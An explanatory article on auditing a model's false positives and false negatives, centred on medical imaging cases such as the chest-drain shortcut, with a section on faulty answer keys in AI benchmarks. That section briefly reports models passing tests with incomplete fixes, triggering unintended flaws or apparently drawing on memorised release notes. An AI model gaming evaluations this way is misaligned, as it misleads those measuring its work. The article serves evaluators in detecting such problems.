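# Expert review of false positives and false negatives to find a model's failure modes

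## What an error audit is and what it looks for

An error audit is a review of the cases that a machine-learning model got wrong. A clinician or other domain expert reviews the false positives and false negatives separately, looking for kinds of cases that the model repeatedly gets wrong. Most published audits concern medical images because a radiologist named the method and radiology has documented it best, but the procedure doesn't require images.

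A model can have a high overall score and still fail badly on one kind of patient. *Generalizable cancer detection from ultra-low-pass WGS via deep contextual modeling* describes a model that uses DNA fragments in a blood sample to detect cancer. On an independent group of test patients, it had an AUC (a common summary of accuracy, explained below) of 0.930, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At the threshold its developers had fixed beforehand, the model caught 88% of liver and biliary cancers but only 29% of head and neck cancers. It would wrongly clear about seven in ten patients with head and neck tumours, which the overall AUC does not show.

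In the blood-test study, the researchers knew each patient's type of cancer, so they could break the result down by type. But often nobody has recorded the distinction that matters. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who named error auditing, and the machine-learning researcher Jared Dunnmon give an invented example in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*. A cancer detector and a group of doctors both find 95% of cancers, and 5% of all the cancers are a rare, aggressive subtype. Out of 1,000 cancers, the model misses 50, and 50 are aggressive, so in the worst case it could miss every aggressive tumour and still find 95% of cancers. The doctors also miss 50, but mostly mild ones, because their training emphasises the dangerous subtype.

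### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

A yes/no classifier either flags a case or passes it. The evaluator compares its answers with a reference standard, the source of the accepted answers, such as surgery records or an expert panel's reading. Four outcomes are possible. The counts below are invented, for a model that checks 1,000 chest X-rays for one condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
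|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the case | 90 true positives | 45 false positives | 135 |
| Model passes the case | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9 true positives and about 50 false positives, and the positive predictive value would drop to roughly 15%.

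The table also makes it easy to see how an average swallows a weak spot. Overall sensitivity is a weighted mean of the sensitivities on each kind of case:

sensitivity = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

where each w is the share of one kind among all cases with the condition, and each s is the model's sensitivity on that kind. Suppose that 80 of the 100 X-rays with the condition show it plainly and 20 show it faintly, and that the model misses 2 of the plain cases and 8 of the faint ones. Its sensitivity is 97.5% on plain cases and 60% on faint ones, and 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 comes to the same respectable 90%. The smaller the group, the less its failures move the total.

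Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at all possible thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. It therefore measures how well the model ranks cases, but a model that ranks cases well can still miss many of them at the threshold in use. The blood test with the AUC of 0.930, for example, had an overall sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 97% at its chosen threshold.

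An auditor starts with the model's operating point, because a case is a false positive or a false negative only relative to a threshold. The right threshold depends on how the model's output will be used. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of models for eye disease, argues that a surveillance tool can favour sensitivity, whereas a model that recommends surgery needs a far higher positive predictive value.

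Auditors also have good reason to review false positives and false negatives separately, because the two can have different causes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, where breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, raised the risk of a false negative. Breast density affected false positives and had no significant association with false negatives. An auditor who pooled the two kinds of error could easily have missed both effects.

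### Errors, failure modes and shortcuts

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an error as any inaccurate output of the system and a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. An error may happen only once, but a failure mode will produce more errors of the same sort whenever those conditions return, often with similar consequences. The purpose of an audit is to find failure modes by examining individual errors.

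Liu and colleagues extend the word "error" to cases where the output is correct but the model plainly reached it by a flawed route. Their example is a skin cancer model that detects the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The model correctly calls a marked melanoma malignant, but the risk of future errors is high because the next melanoma may be unmarked, or the next harmless mole may have ink beside it. This extension seems sensible, though it makes the audit harder. Comparing outputs with the reference standard reveals wrong answers, but not flawed routes to right ones. To find those, the auditor also has to examine correct cases and infer what the model relied on, which is less certain than checking whether an output is wrong.

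The ink mark is an example of a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no valid connection with the task. Shortcuts are common because the same training data usually permit many solutions, only one of which the developer intended (Oakden-Rayner, 2021, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*). A human expert relies on features that make biological sense, but a model will use any feature that is learnable and useful. An image classifier may therefore label any canine on snow a wolf. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, the shortcut works on them too and the score stays high.

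A subclass is a recognisable kind of case within a labelled class. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, which differ in appearance and outlook. Some subclasses differ only in appearance, such as fluid around the lung, which looks different when the patient is lying down. A dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unlabelled subclasses on which the model performs better or worse than it does overall. The term comes from genetics, where it refers to unrecognised variation within a population. Epidemiologists call a similar problem in diagnostic tests "spectrum effects".

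Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, first showed the effect on everyday photographs, where they could control it. They used CIFAR-100, a public collection of 60,000 images in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses, and trained a model on the broad labels alone. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points lower than accuracy on its whole class. When the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses dropped by 66% on average, so chance does not explain most of the spread. They then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but someone with only the broad labels would have seen accuracy on marine mammals fall from 69% to 65%, and might have ignored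 it.

From these experiments and from X-ray data, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identify four conditions that make a subclass prone to failure. It may be rare, its labels may be unreliable, its distinguishing features may be subtle, or it may lack a shortcut present in the rest of the class. For example, a chest X-ray model may detect a collapsed lung by relying on the drains that doctors insert to treat it. Patient records may not help to locate such subclasses. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failure modes do not always match the information most readily available to developers.

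### Three ways to find a weak subclass

The term "error auditing" dates from the first version of the hidden stratification paper, in which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and Ré (2019) presented it alongside two other methods.

- **Schema completion.** Experts decide in advance which subclasses matter and label them on the test cases. On a set of hip X-rays labelled in this way, a model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% managed 90.0% on subtle fractures.
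- **Error auditing.** An expert looks through the model's outputs for unexpected regularities, such as a recognisable subclass that turns up more often among the errors than among the correct answers.
- **Algorithmic measurement.** A program, typically one that clusters similar cases, searches for groups with a high error rate. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its members have in common.

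With schema completion, a professional body could agree on the list of subclasses once, and regulators could demand results for every item on it. But it protects only against failures somebody foresaw, and the list has no natural end. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin disease dataset with over 2,000 diagnostic categories that still left out important visual subsets. An error audit starts from what the model got wrong, so it can find a subclass that nobody thought to list, and it takes less labour. But it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, and a rare subclass with a very high error rate may contribute only a case or two to the errors under review. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose using the two together, with the auditor starting from the list and adding each newly found subclass to it.

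Algorithmic search was the least dependable of the three in 2019, when simple clustering separated the relevant subclasses in some datasets but not in others. It has since improved. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that algorithmic search can systematically find performance gaps in medical imaging, both in synthetic tests and in real data where the subgroups were unknown beforehand.

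### Where the habit came from

Model developers have long done a simpler version of this work, called error analysis. They sample misclassified examples, group them by apparent cause and fix the largest group first, usually to raise the model's score. Medicine has its own tradition of case review, in which hospital departments re-examine deaths, complications and missed diagnoses to find out what went wrong. In case review, harm matters more than frequency, so one kind of fatal mistake can outweigh many trivial ones. Oakden-Rayner's thesis describes the medical version as a shift from asking how well the model performs to asking about the worst mistake it can make.

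Work on "algorithmic audits" in radiology, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite as a forerunner, combined the two traditions. Liu and colleagues later made the reading of errors part of a larger procedure, which they adapted from a framework for internal audits of AI systems. That framework already included failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing what could go wrong and ranking the risks. Liu and colleagues call the review of false positives and false negatives as groups "exploratory error analysis". SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI, also make an analysis of error cases a minimum requirement.

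Clinical experience of human error is a poor guide to a model's errors, so reviewers need to examine the model's errors directly. According to Liu and colleagues, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, which occur when the finding is subtle, the reader does not search the whole image, or the reader stops after finding one abnormality. A model does not stop searching partway through an image, so a model and a radiologist with equal scores can be expected to fail on different patients.

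### The steps of an audit

An audit of the hypothetical chest X-ray model would begin by separately collecting its 10 false negatives and 45 false positives at the chosen operating point, along with some correctly handled cases for comparison. The auditor would then verify the errors, because the reference standard can itself be wrong, and remove any "false positive" that actually shows the condition.

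Then the auditor describes what remains, case by case, and looks for features that recur. Eight of the ten missed X-rays, say, show the condition only faintly. That is still a suspicion, since faint cases might be just as common among the X-rays the model got right. To test it, the auditor marks every case of the condition in the test set as plain or faint and compares the error rates: 8 misses in 20 faint cases against 2 in 80 plain ones. (An audit of a hip fracture detector did the same for abnormal bones.)

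The last step is to act on the result. A developer can retrain the model with more faint cases, or lower the threshold for flagging an X-ray and accept more false alarms. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can have a radiologist check the X-rays the model does not flag, restrict the model's use, or withdraw it.

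## Collecting the errors and checking that they are errors

An audit begins with a file on each case, containing the exact input the model received, the model's output and score, and the reference answer. The exact input matters because experts can usually see more information than the model was given, and a miss looks much less excusable to an expert who can also see the patient's later scans.

Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, measured how much the choice of input can affect a model's performance. They used GE Aerospace's repair records for one type of cockpit display. Each repair leaves three pieces of text: the customer's complaint, the technician's report after diagnosis, and a note of the repair itself. They trained models to predict which parts the shop had replaced, and scored them from 0 to 1 using macro-F1, which penalises both misses and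 false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The models scored 0.33 from the complaint, 0.78 from the technician's report and 0.91 from the repair note. An auditor who used the technician's report to judge the model that read only the complaint would be faulting it for lacking information that nobody had discovered when the complaint was written.

For each case, the auditor also needs to know the hospital, the scanner and its settings, the date, and who supplied the label and from what evidence. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* (Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Some of its false alarms were scans that showed changes from brain surgery. The model made these errors because the specialists who annotated its training scans had labelled post-operative collections as bleeding. An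 auditor with only the images would probably have concluded that the model could not tell surgical changes from bleeding, when it was reproducing a pattern in its training labels.

The sample of correctly handled cases serves as a comparison, and mixing it with the errors also keeps reviewers from knowing which cases the model got wrong.

It helps to decide early what counts as one error. In *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a commercial model on 387 chest films of feverish patients at a South Korean military hospital. They list 21 false positives, six of them caused by lettering on the patient's shirt, but their reported specificity corresponds to only 17 wrongly flagged films, presumably because some films had more than one false mark.

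### How the threshold decides which cases are errors

The list of errors depends on the operating point. The seven X-rays below are invented.

| X-ray | Condition | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | 0.92 | correct | correct | correct |
| B | present | 0.55 | correct | correct | false negative |
| C | present | 0.34 | correct | false negative | false negative |
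| D | present | 0.08 | false negative | false negative | false negative |
| E | absent | 0.71 | false positive | false positive | correct |
| F | absent | 0.41 | false positive | correct | correct |
| G | absent | 0.12 | correct | correct | correct |

At a threshold of 0.3, the auditor reads D, E and F. At 0.8, the auditor reads B, C and D, and there are no false positives. Only D is an error at all three thresholds.

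So the auditor should collect errors at the threshold the hospital will use, and keep the scores. A small change in the threshold would correct a case like B or C, but no sensible threshold would correct D, which has the lowest score in the set even though the condition is present. Cases like D are good to read first, partly because changing the threshold cannot fix them and partly because such a confident disagreement may mean the reference is wrong.

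A model can have more than one threshold. The pneumonia model came with two preset thresholds, and Kim and colleagues used the more sensitive one because they thought missing a case of pneumonia was worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. The haemorrhage model had a separate threshold for each of five types of bleeding, ranging from 0.20 to 0.47, and flagged a scan if any score reached its threshold. An auditor of that model would need to know which type of bleeding triggered each flag.

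### Four kinds of apparent error

The model may be right when it disagrees with the reference, so the auditor has to work out why they disagree. There are four main possibilities.

| Kind | What the auditor finds | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The reference is right, and the input contained enough to reach it | It goes forward to the search for patterns |
| Reference error | The accepted answer is wrong, or answers a different question | The auditor corrects the answer and marks the case again |
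| Insufficient input | The reference is right, but nobody could reach it from this input | The auditor reports it separately, as a limit of the whole system |
| Missing label | None of the available labels fits the case | The developer adds a label or narrows the model's stated scope |

Salehinejad and colleagues ran their haemorrhage-detection model on all 5,965 non-contrast head CT scans that a Toronto emergency department performed in 2019. A research assistant had labelled the scans from the radiologists' written reports. Measured against these reference labels, the model had 59 false negatives and 313 false positives. Three neuroradiologists re-read every scan on which the model and the reference disagreed. On two scans the reference was wrong because the reporting radiologist had missed a haemorrhage that the model found.

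The panel also judged 17 of the 59 false negatives (29%) and 16 of the 313 false positives (5%) to be equivocal. The specialists could not settle whether these scans showed blood, even with earlier and later scans to compare, so these cases are closer to insufficient input than to reference error. The researchers counted equivocal scans as positive, reasoning that a triage tool should send them to a radiologist, and this lowered the model's reported performance. Another team could reasonably have excluded them, so it is better to choose the rule for equivocal scans before seeing the results.

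A reference can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *A deep-learning classifier identifies patients with clinical heart failure using whole-slide images*, Nirschl, Janowczyk and colleagues (2018) trained a model to recognise heart failure from stained slices of heart muscle. Their patients with heart failure had received a transplant or a mechanical pump, and the comparison group was organ donors with no history of the condition. Both this model and a second one, built on hand-designed image features, classed several donors as having heart failure with very high confidence. Two pathologists re-examined the donors' tissue without knowing their clinical history. They agreed that two donors had severe disease, while the others had milder changes or flaws from slide preparation.

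Those two donors were correctly labelled as having no history of heart failure, but the label described medical history and the model classified images of tissue. The researchers renamed the positive class "abnormal or heart failure" and moved the two donors into it. With the new labels, accuracy on the test patients rose from 94.0% to 96.2%. The researchers justified the move partly with a cluster analysis in which the two donors did not group with the other donors, but that analysis used the second model's image features, so it was hardly independent evidence.

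Insufficient input can account for most of a model's misses. In the pneumonia study, 24 of the 83 patients with pneumonia had disease that showed on a CT scan but not on the chest film, which was the only image the model received. The model's sensitivity was 58.3% on all the films from patients with pneumonia and 81.7% on those where the disease was visible. Those percentages imply that it missed 35 films, 24 of which showed no visible disease. Three emergency physicians who read the same films had a combined sensitivity of 53.2%, so the model's sensitivity was not unusually low.

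Whether to set those 24 films aside depends on what the audit is for. A developer who wants to improve the model can learn little from them. But a hospital has to count them if it wants to know whether a clear result makes it safe to send a patient home, because all 24 patients had pneumonia.

The GE Aerospace audit found a few missing labels. Maintenance engineers reviewed all 168 errors that a model had made on 1,279 technicians' reports. The reference labels came from the company's parts transactions and recorded whether the shop had replaced the processor, the key panel, both or neither. In seven cases the fault was elsewhere. One unit, for example, had failed its power tests and needed a new power-supply card, so all four possible answers were wrong.

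The engineers counted 35 cases as model errors. In the remaining 126, or three quarters, the technician's text supported the model's answer and the parts record contradicted it. In one case, the technician traced a blank display to the processor card and separately noted a damaged key panel. The model predicted that the shop had replaced both, but the parts record listed only the key panel. The parts record may still be correct in some of these cases. Here, the shop may have replaced only the key panel, in which case the model was wrong because it followed the text. Sorting these cases would have required evidence from outside both records, such as the display unit itself.

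### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models have the same problem, and it gets worse as models improve. As genuine errors become rarer, flawed questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, using answers supplied by the physicists who contributed them. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. The researchers took these failures back to the contributors, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the contributors corrected these mistakes, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated check after the final runs found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and the marking now accepts any convention the agents chose.

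Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to sort the apparent errors on six existing physics benchmarks. They needed an extra category for grader errors, in which the model's answer agrees with the reference but the marking program marks it wrong. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 cases the physicists reviewed were the model's fault. They reviewed only questions that one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had apparently got wrong on every attempt. Faulty questions are concentrated in that group, so the other 97% of cases do not show how common faulty questions are across those benchmarks.

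Reviewers can repair a flawed question or exclude it, and the choice affects what the new score means. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they excluded flawed questions instead of repairing them, and the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The new score there covers 116 questions instead of 202, so some of the rise may come from the change of questions.

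Software benchmarks use tests in place of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model writes a fix for a described problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified any flaw they reported.

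They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Of the four kinds, this is a reference error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. This is insufficient input, because nobody could know about the other two bugs from the description.

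The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Three experts had already screened each task for such faults in 2024. The later reviewers evidently knew where to look because they had a strong model's failed attempts.

### Blind adjudication

Adjudication means deciding the right answer to a disputed case. It is blind if the reviewers do not know what the model or the reference answered. A careful version goes like this:

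1. Before anyone reads a case, the audit team writes down what counts as a positive, which categories the reviewers may use and how it will treat a case that stays undecided.
2. Someone outside the review shuffles the false positives and false negatives together with correctly handled cases, and removes the model's output, its score and the reference answer. A reviewer who knows that every case in the pile is a dispute already has a clue to the answer.
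3. At least two qualified reviewers work separately from the input the model had, and nothing else. Each records an answer and a level of confidence, and may answer "cannot tell".
4. The reviewers then see the other evidence, such as follow-up scans, laboratory results or surgery notes, and answer again. If the right answer emerges only now, the input was probably insufficient.
5. A third reviewer, a vote or a discussion settles any disagreement. The team keeps the original answers so that it can report how often the reviewers agreed.
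6. Only then does the team reveal the model's output and the reference answer, sort the case into one of the four kinds and correct the reference where necessary. It reports the score before and after.

None of the audits above did all of this. The neuroradiologists read only disputed scans and had the original reports open, so they could work out the model's answer. If the report found no bleeding, the model must have flagged the scan. The GE engineers saw the text, the label and the prediction side by side, and Ihshaish and colleagues accept that this may have biased them towards the model's reading. People who already know an answer tend to find it obvious. The engineers also did not record how often they agreed with one another.

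OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* comes closer. It describes a later audit of the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 to be broken. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. The filter may have been that accurate, but the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so it is hard to rule out that they had come to expect faults.

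Blinding also does not help a reviewer who cannot do the task. Nirschl and colleagues asked two pathologists to identify heart failure from the same image regions that the model received, a task pathologists do not normally do. Each classified about 75% of the patients correctly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. More reviewers with that accuracy would help less than better evidence, such as the CT scans that confirmed the pneumonia cases.

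### Errors that nobody re-reads

Most of the re-reading described so far began with cases where the model and the reference disagreed, an approach epidemiologists call discrepant analysis. It saves a lot of work, but on a yes/no task it misses every case where the model and the reference are both wrong, because they then give the same answer.

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the model is truly wrong on 100 and the reference on 50, and that 20 cases belong to both groups. The two then disagree on 80 + 30 = 110 cases, and the model appears to have an error rate of 11%. A faultless panel re-reads the 110, corrects the 30 wrong references and leaves 80 model errors, or 8%. The true rate is 10%. In general, if m is the number of true model errors, r the number of reference errors and b the number of cases in both groups:

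apparent errors = m + r − 2b

errors left after re-reading the disagreements = m − b

The apparent figure may be too high or too low. The figure after re-reading can never be too high, but it will be too low unless b is zero. This makes the model look better than it is, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

How much this matters depends on whether the two sets of errors are related. If they were unrelated, b would be about 5 in this example, and the error rate after re-reading would be 9.5%, which is close to the true rate. But they are often related. A model that learns from radiologists' reports can learn to miss what radiologists miss, and a faint finding is hard for both. In the heart study, the second look went to donors whom the models had flagged, so a donor with diseased tissue whom both models had passed would have stayed in the healthy group and counted as a correct prediction.

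Benchmarks that accept wrong answers raise the same difficulty. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an AI agent reads about a known software flaw and writes an input that triggers it. The benchmark accepts any input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. In one run by the model GLM-5.3, 1,286 answers passed. Ding and Wu concluded that 89 of them triggered a flaw other than the intended one and that the evidence on another 10 was insufficient. Excluding all 99 lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. An audit of only the failed answers would have missed all 89. A language model made many of the judgements behind these figures, so the exact numbers need checking.

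OpenAI found suspicious successes on SWE-bench Verified as well. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task description did not ask for, apparently memorized from the project's release notes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests.

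The remedy is to re-read a random sample of the agreements too. Ding and Wu did this for their own labels on the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. A language model had labelled each task in two separate rounds, and the rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Both rounds used the same model and instructions, so the same mistake could appear in both. Blind reviewers checked a sample of the 1,400, which led to two corrections.

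A small sample can miss shared errors. In the invented example above, 20 of the 890 agreements are shared errors, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two on average, and about one time in ten it would contain none. Salehinejad and colleagues had a radiologist check 600 randomly chosen scans and their reports, and found no scan with the wrong overall label. That sample is large, but the check was mainly meant to catch reports that the research assistant had misread, and a radiologist with the original report open may well repeat its mistakes.

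## Reading the errors and naming a pattern

After the team sets aside the cases with wrong labels or unusable inputs, the auditor reads the remaining errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the aim is to find features that the errors share and to pick out individual errors that are surprising.

### From single cases to categories

The auditor reads the false negatives and false positives separately. For each missed case, the auditor looks for what made the condition hard to detect, or for something that the detected cases had and this one lacked. For each false alarm, the auditor looks for what resembled the condition. A model that outputs a number, such as a child's bone age, has no false negatives or false positives, so Liu and colleagues suggest reading the cases with the largest numerical errors.

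The auditor briefly describes each case in ordinary words before choosing any category. The table below shows five invented examples, all of collapsed lungs that a chest X-ray model missed.

| Film | Free description | Categories added later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thin rim of air at the top of the left lung, partly behind the collarbone | Small collapse; overlapping bone |
| 2 | Patient lying down, air has collected low in the chest | Lying down |
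| 3 | Thin rim of air on the right, film very dark | Small collapse; poor exposure |
| 4 | Large collapse, obvious at a glance | None (surprising error) |
| 5 | Thin rim of air on the left, patient lying down | Small collapse; lying down |

The auditor describes only what is on the film. "The collarbone confused the model" is a theory, and an auditor who writes it down at film 1 will probably start looking for collarbones.

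After a first pass, the auditor groups similar descriptions and names each group. The named groups form an error taxonomy. The auditor then goes through the pile again, because the early descriptions were written before the categories existed and may leave out a detail that later proved important. A film can belong to several categories. If the auditor had to choose only one for film 1, the count for either "small collapse" or "overlapping bone" would be one case short.

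It makes sense to merge categories that readers cannot tell apart. CXR14, a public collection of chest films, has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, but a radiologist can rarely distinguish them without clinical information. Oakden-Rayner judged that any new labels for these categories would probably be idiosyncratic.

Comparing missed cases with correctly handled ones matters most when the missed cases lack something. People describe what they see in a film and don't list what is absent, such as a drain, pacemaker or feeding tube. An auditor who reads only the misses may therefore find nothing odd about them, and notice the difference only after seeing that most of the detected cases contain an extra object.

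Some groups of errors have no pattern that the auditor can find. In a collection of arm and shoulder X-rays, Oakden-Rayner found an unexpected number of shoulder films labeled "abnormal" that looked normal. A closer look revealed a few subtle fractures and two bone lesions that the first reading had missed, but most of the films showed no identifiable disease and no common feature. These were label errors rather than model errors, but an audit of model errors can also fail to find a pattern, and that has to be an acceptable result.

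Oakden-Rayner's thesis also contains an audit of a hip fracture detector, which shows how few errors an auditor may have to work with. On 400 hip X-rays, half of them with fractures, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. A radiologist read all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones or joints seemed too common among them. Two of the missed fractures and the false alarm had this feature. It helps to read false positives and false negatives separately, but the auditor should also compare the resulting categories, since one feature can cause errors in both directions.

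Another missed fracture was surprising because the broken bone had moved far out of place, which a doctor would be unlikely to overlook. Radiologists check a smooth curve along the inner edge of the hip, called Shenton's line, which a fracture normally interrupts. In this patient, the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve, which the audit suggests may have led the model to classify the hip as intact. The audit calls this explanation speculative, and one case cannot settle it. The case is still worth recording because an auditor who finds a second one like it would then have stronger evidence of a pattern.

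### The chest-drain audit

The best-known error audit concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a DenseNet-121, a widely used type of image-recognition network, that John Zech had trained on CXR14. This dataset contains 112,120 frontal chest films from 30,805 patients, and software extracted its labels for 14 findings from radiologists' reports. The network performed about as well as an earlier, much-publicised model.

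A radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and saw that films without a chest drain were heavily over-represented among the missed pneumothoraces. Oakden-Rayner then labeled every pneumothorax film in the test set "chest drain" or "no chest drain" so the team could measure performance on each group.

| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
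| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Reported positive predictive value | not given | 0.90 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.77 means that the model ranks a random film without pneumothorax above a random undrained pneumothorax 23% of the time. For a pneumothorax with a drain, this happens 6% of the time. The second row uses a threshold so permissive that the model flags half of the films without pneumothorax. Even then, it misses 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of those with a drain.

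The paper also states that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, but this is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If both groups are compared with the same films, the overall AUC must be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs. An 80% share would give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, whereas the reported 0.87 implies a share closer to 60%.

The positive predictive values of 0.90 and 0.60 may describe the accuracy of the dataset's labels, not the accuracy of the model. The figures 80%, 90% and 60% all appear with a different meaning in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner's earlier check of the labels by eye. In that review, 80% of the pneumothorax films had drains, and 90% of the pneumothorax labels were correct overall, but 60% were correct on films without drains. The AUCs and sensitivities do not have this problem, so they are the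 better evidence for a gap.

The radiologist who audited the errors had already noticed the drains in the earlier review, while looking through the pneumothorax films as a class. The audit therefore shows that an expert can connect a known feature of the data with a model's errors, but it is weaker evidence that reading the errors alone would have revealed the drains.

The model does worst on pneumothorax patients without a chest drain, who are also the ones who most need it. A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, and often the lung has re-expanded and the film shows no collapse. Flagging such a film tells the doctor nothing new. Patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed have no drain, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Small untreated ones are also subtle, and radiologists commonly miss them, so a second reader would be most useful for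 these patients. A hospital or regulator that saw only the overall AUC of 0.87 would overestimate how well the model finds them.

A model can avoid this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model for it in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*. They treated a difference in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, which is a third of the gap in the CXR14 audit. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which pressure builds in the chest. The model was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined, including patients with drains.

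### What the expert contributes

Anyone who can program can compare two groups of films once they have been separated, but the radiologist in the chest-drain audit first had to recognise that the tube was a drain and know that a drain is a treatment, not part of the disease. An analyst who didn't know that drains are a treatment might have decided that the model was simply better on easy cases, or even that the tube was a legitimate sign of pneumothorax.

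Recognizing a feature such as a chest drain is easier to teach. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers, who had a background in data science and none in medicine, studied annotation guidelines and then looked for drains on 3,709 CXR14 films. A drain detector trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.92 against the non-experts' labels and 0.90 against a radiologist's, so the two sets of labels were similar enough for this purpose.

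But these annotators already knew that drains mattered, because radiologists had pointed it out. Their result suggests that an expert could find and define the pattern, and trained assistants could then mark the easier features on thousands of cases. Cheplygina and colleagues are more cautious. They say that reliable evaluation always needs expert involvement, and they spent a lot of time learning the task, which paid crowd workers probably would not do. For an audit, a sensible compromise would be to have the expert check a random sample of the assistants' marks and every case the assistants found doubtful.

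Sometimes an expert can see that the category itself is wrong. Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the CXR14 films labelled "emphysema" showed air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema). The label was meant for a lung disease, but the software that extracted labels from the reports had not distinguished the two. If a model learned to recognise the lung disease and marked a film showing only air under the skin as negative, this would count as a false negative, and an analyst without medical training would have little reason to question it.

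### Reading errors or listing subclasses in advance

The main alternative to an error audit is schema completion, which means labelling subclasses listed in advance. The hip fracture study used both methods on the same 400 films, a rare direct comparison.

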